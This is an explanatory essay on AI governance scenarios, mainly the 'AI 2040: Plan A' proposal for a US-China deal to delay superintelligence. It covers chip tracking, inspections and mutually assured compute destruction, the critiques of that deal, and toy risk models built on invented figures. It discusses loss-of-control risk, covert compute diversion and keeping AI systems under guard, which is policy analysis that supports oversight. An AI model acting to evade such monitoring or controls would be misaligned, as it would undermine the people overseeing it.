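*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates stopping the development of advanced AI. In their preferred scenario, "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI, then stop its development until they know how to continue safely, which could take decades. In "US National Project", the American government races ahead and takes control of AI worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", progress is slow because each country threatens to sabotage the others' projects.

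| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

"Lock-in" here means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a global dictatorship. These ratings are the two writers' judgments, and each assumes that its scenario happens. The halt looks safest partly because its ratings leave out the difficulty of arranging one, which counts as a separate drawback.

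The scenarios are still useful because they distinguish kinds of coordination that a single scale would combine. A successful US National Project would leave one decider, as would some world governments, but it would do so by defeating its rivals. Threat of Sabotage slows AI much as a treaty might, but with high enmity between states. It also requires AI projects to be secure enough that terrorists can't steal the technology, yet open enough that rival governments can see their progress and sabotage them.

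Barnett and Scher also show how one scenario could lead to another. For instance, countries that begin by threatening sabotage might later agree on inspections. A model that gave each scenario a fixed level of coordination would leave out such changes.

### The deal in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes one agreement in much more detail. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and considers it unlikely to happen. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains the agreement's terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

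The deal starts with chips, because the most capable AI needs huge numbers of them and only a few factories can make them. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing. Other inspectors watch the factories. Alexander reports an estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take another one or two years to develop.

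The two countries then set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Companies still compete but must publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios (2026) that they should reveal everything except model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. In the mid-2030s, developers pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make more powerful AI safe. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are safe, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

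Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, explains how each side could destroy the other's computing power if the other cheats, an arrangement the project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Under the plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily attack them, and China puts its own in Canada. American chips also stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from China, and Chinese chips likewise depend on messages from the United States.

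The deal therefore raises transparency and enforcement power but requires very little trust. It also increases the number of deciders, because published research helps more companies and countries reach the frontier.

Alexander gives several reasons for the world not to wait much longer than 2040. Arms agreements tend to collapse, and the longer this one has to last, the more likely it is to fail. A secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips might reach superintelligence after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods could eventually let a small laboratory build dangerous AI. The world would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the cumulative risk from these grows with every year of delay.

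### What carries the result

The timetable depends on how much computing power a country can hide. Comments on *Additional research for Plan A* quote the project's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal. The project's members disagreed about this subject while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain. Ordinary devices are less of a worry because, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one leading model would take about 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret.

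A discovery that let researchers build superintelligence with far fewer chips would defeat the plan, even if inspectors counted chips accurately. As thezvi observes, making AI safe must also be hard enough that the world needs such a deal, but easy enough that researchers can finish before the deal falls apart.

The scenario also assumes that the American government makes good decisions throughout, while other countries behave as they realistically would. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are predictions and which are hopes. The assumption also makes it hard to separate the effect of the deal from the effect of good American decisions.

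### Objections and replies

Davidson objects mainly that the deal restricts AI methods while allowing computing power to keep growing. By his reading of the project's figures, computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year could last two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Growing computing power also limited how long a pause could hold in Gan's model.

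He also doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Suppose China discovers that the United States has cheated. It can destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it can keep its data centres and join the race. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage the punishment that the deal depends on. Carrying out the threat would also require more destruction over time, because once robots can quickly rebuild chip factories, each side would have to destroy most of the other's industry as well.

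*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, replies that a faster takeoff need not be more dangerous if researchers have learned much more about safety by then. The project allows computing power to grow because a secret programme can copy published methods but cannot copy chips. Forethought suggests starting instead with a limit on chips and slow progress in methods. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable chips they had already built. The project considers this version worth studying.

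A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement went further by proposing to dismantle the chip industry, so that a collapse would leave countries 10 to 20 years from restarting the race. One of the scenario's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. The drawback is that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had many.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job, which American regulators consider too dangerous. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. Governments might reasonably refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms. A member of the project replied that even an agreement without a dispute procedure would be much better than the present situation,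 and invited others to propose one.

The same critic doubts that China would want the deal, because China leads in batteries, robots and many other industries and may expect to catch up in AI. The reply was that whichever country expects to fall behind has the stronger reason to agree. This is true, but both countries have to agree at the same time. If China stops worrying about falling behind just as the United States begins to, they may never both prefer the deal to a race at once.

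Other critics fear what governments would do with the monitoring system. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that it would detect countries that broke the deal but would not prevent governments from abusing their power over their own citizens. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already look inside data centres, and that the deal would let the public and other countries see more too. Public research would make some abuses harder to hide, but it would not stop a government from reading what people ask their AI systems. The project also concedes that the two countries could later adopt a more authoritarian version of the deal.

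### Building coordination into a model of risk

A modeller comparing long-run scenarios can start by separating coordination into components, such as enmity and transparency, and deciding which risks each one changes.

The effects of coordination will differ by technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hazard rate without coordination is 1% a year, of which 0.5 percentage points come from wars between states, 0.3 from small groups with pathogens and 0.2 from accidents in government programmes. Coordination might cut these to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.4%, with the smallest proportional reduction in the risk from small groups.

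The danger continues until people have reliable defences. States that race develop them in 20 years, while coordinated states work more slowly. If *h* is the hazard rate and *T* the number of years, the chance of catastrophe in that time is

1 − e^(−hT)

Without coordination, the annual hazard is 1% and defences take 20 years, so the cumulative risk before they are ready is 18.1%. With coordination, the annual hazard is 0.4%, and the cumulative risk is 14.8% if defences take 40 years but 21.3% if they take 60. The cumulative risks are equal if defences take 50 years with coordination, because a hazard two and a half times lower takes two and a half times as long to add up to the same total.

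If pathogens became easier to make and the risk from small groups doubled in both worlds, the hazard rates would be 1.3% in the fragmented world and 0.6% in the coordinated one. The break-even point would fall to about 43 years. Coordination would prevent more catastrophes each year than before, but the slower, coordinated world would spend longer exposed to a danger that coordination does little to reduce.

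So far the calculation leaves out the step risk of introducing the defences. Suppose they rely on a powerful AI that might go disastrously wrong when people first use it. Let *s* be the chance of this, 20% after a race and 10% after a coordinated effort. The total risk is

1 − (1 − s) × e^(−hT)

This gives a total of 34.5% without coordination. With coordination, the total is 23.3% after 40 years and 29.2% after 60, so the 60-year path now looks better than racing instead of worse. The break-even point moves from 50 years to about 79.

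### Agreements that end and dangers that change them

The 40-year figure assumes that the agreement lasts for all 40 years. Suppose it collapses after 25. The hazard rate returns to 1%, and the states race and finish in five years. They have built up so much computing power that the final step is very fast and has a 30% chance of disaster. The total risk is then 39.8%, higher than if they had never agreed. If these are the only two possibilities, the agreement lowers the overall risk only if it has at least a 32% chance of lasting.

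Danger can also change coordination, which the SSPs don't allow for. A simple model of this has the world move between having an agreement and not having one. Suppose a world without an agreement has a 5% chance of a near miss each year, half of all near misses frighten governments into an agreement, and an existing agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. In the long run, the world will have an agreement about a third of the time, and the average hazard rate will be about 0.8%.

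If better safeguards halved the number of near misses but prevented no catastrophes, the world would have an agreement only a fifth of the time, and the average hazard rate would rise to 0.88%. Real safeguards would usually prevent some catastrophes too, which could easily outweigh this effect. An accident can also cause an existing agreement to collapse, if each side blames the other.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, a modeller should report results for a range of them. The table gives the total risk for a coordinated world that takes 40 years and whose agreement holds, against 34.5% for the uncoordinated world.

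| Yearly hazard with coordination | Step risk of 5% | Step risk of 10% | Step risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12.3% | 16.9% | 26.2% |
| 0.4% | 19.0% | 23.3% | 31.8% |
| 0.8% | 31.0% | 34.6% | 41.9% |

Coordination helps in seven of the nine cases, makes almost no difference in one and does clear harm in one. But the nine cases are not equally likely, because states that trust each other enough to keep the yearly hazard low would probably also share what they learn about safety, which lowers the step risk. The best and worst corners of the table are therefore more likely than if the two risks were unrelated, and a modeller who draws them independently will report too narrow a range.
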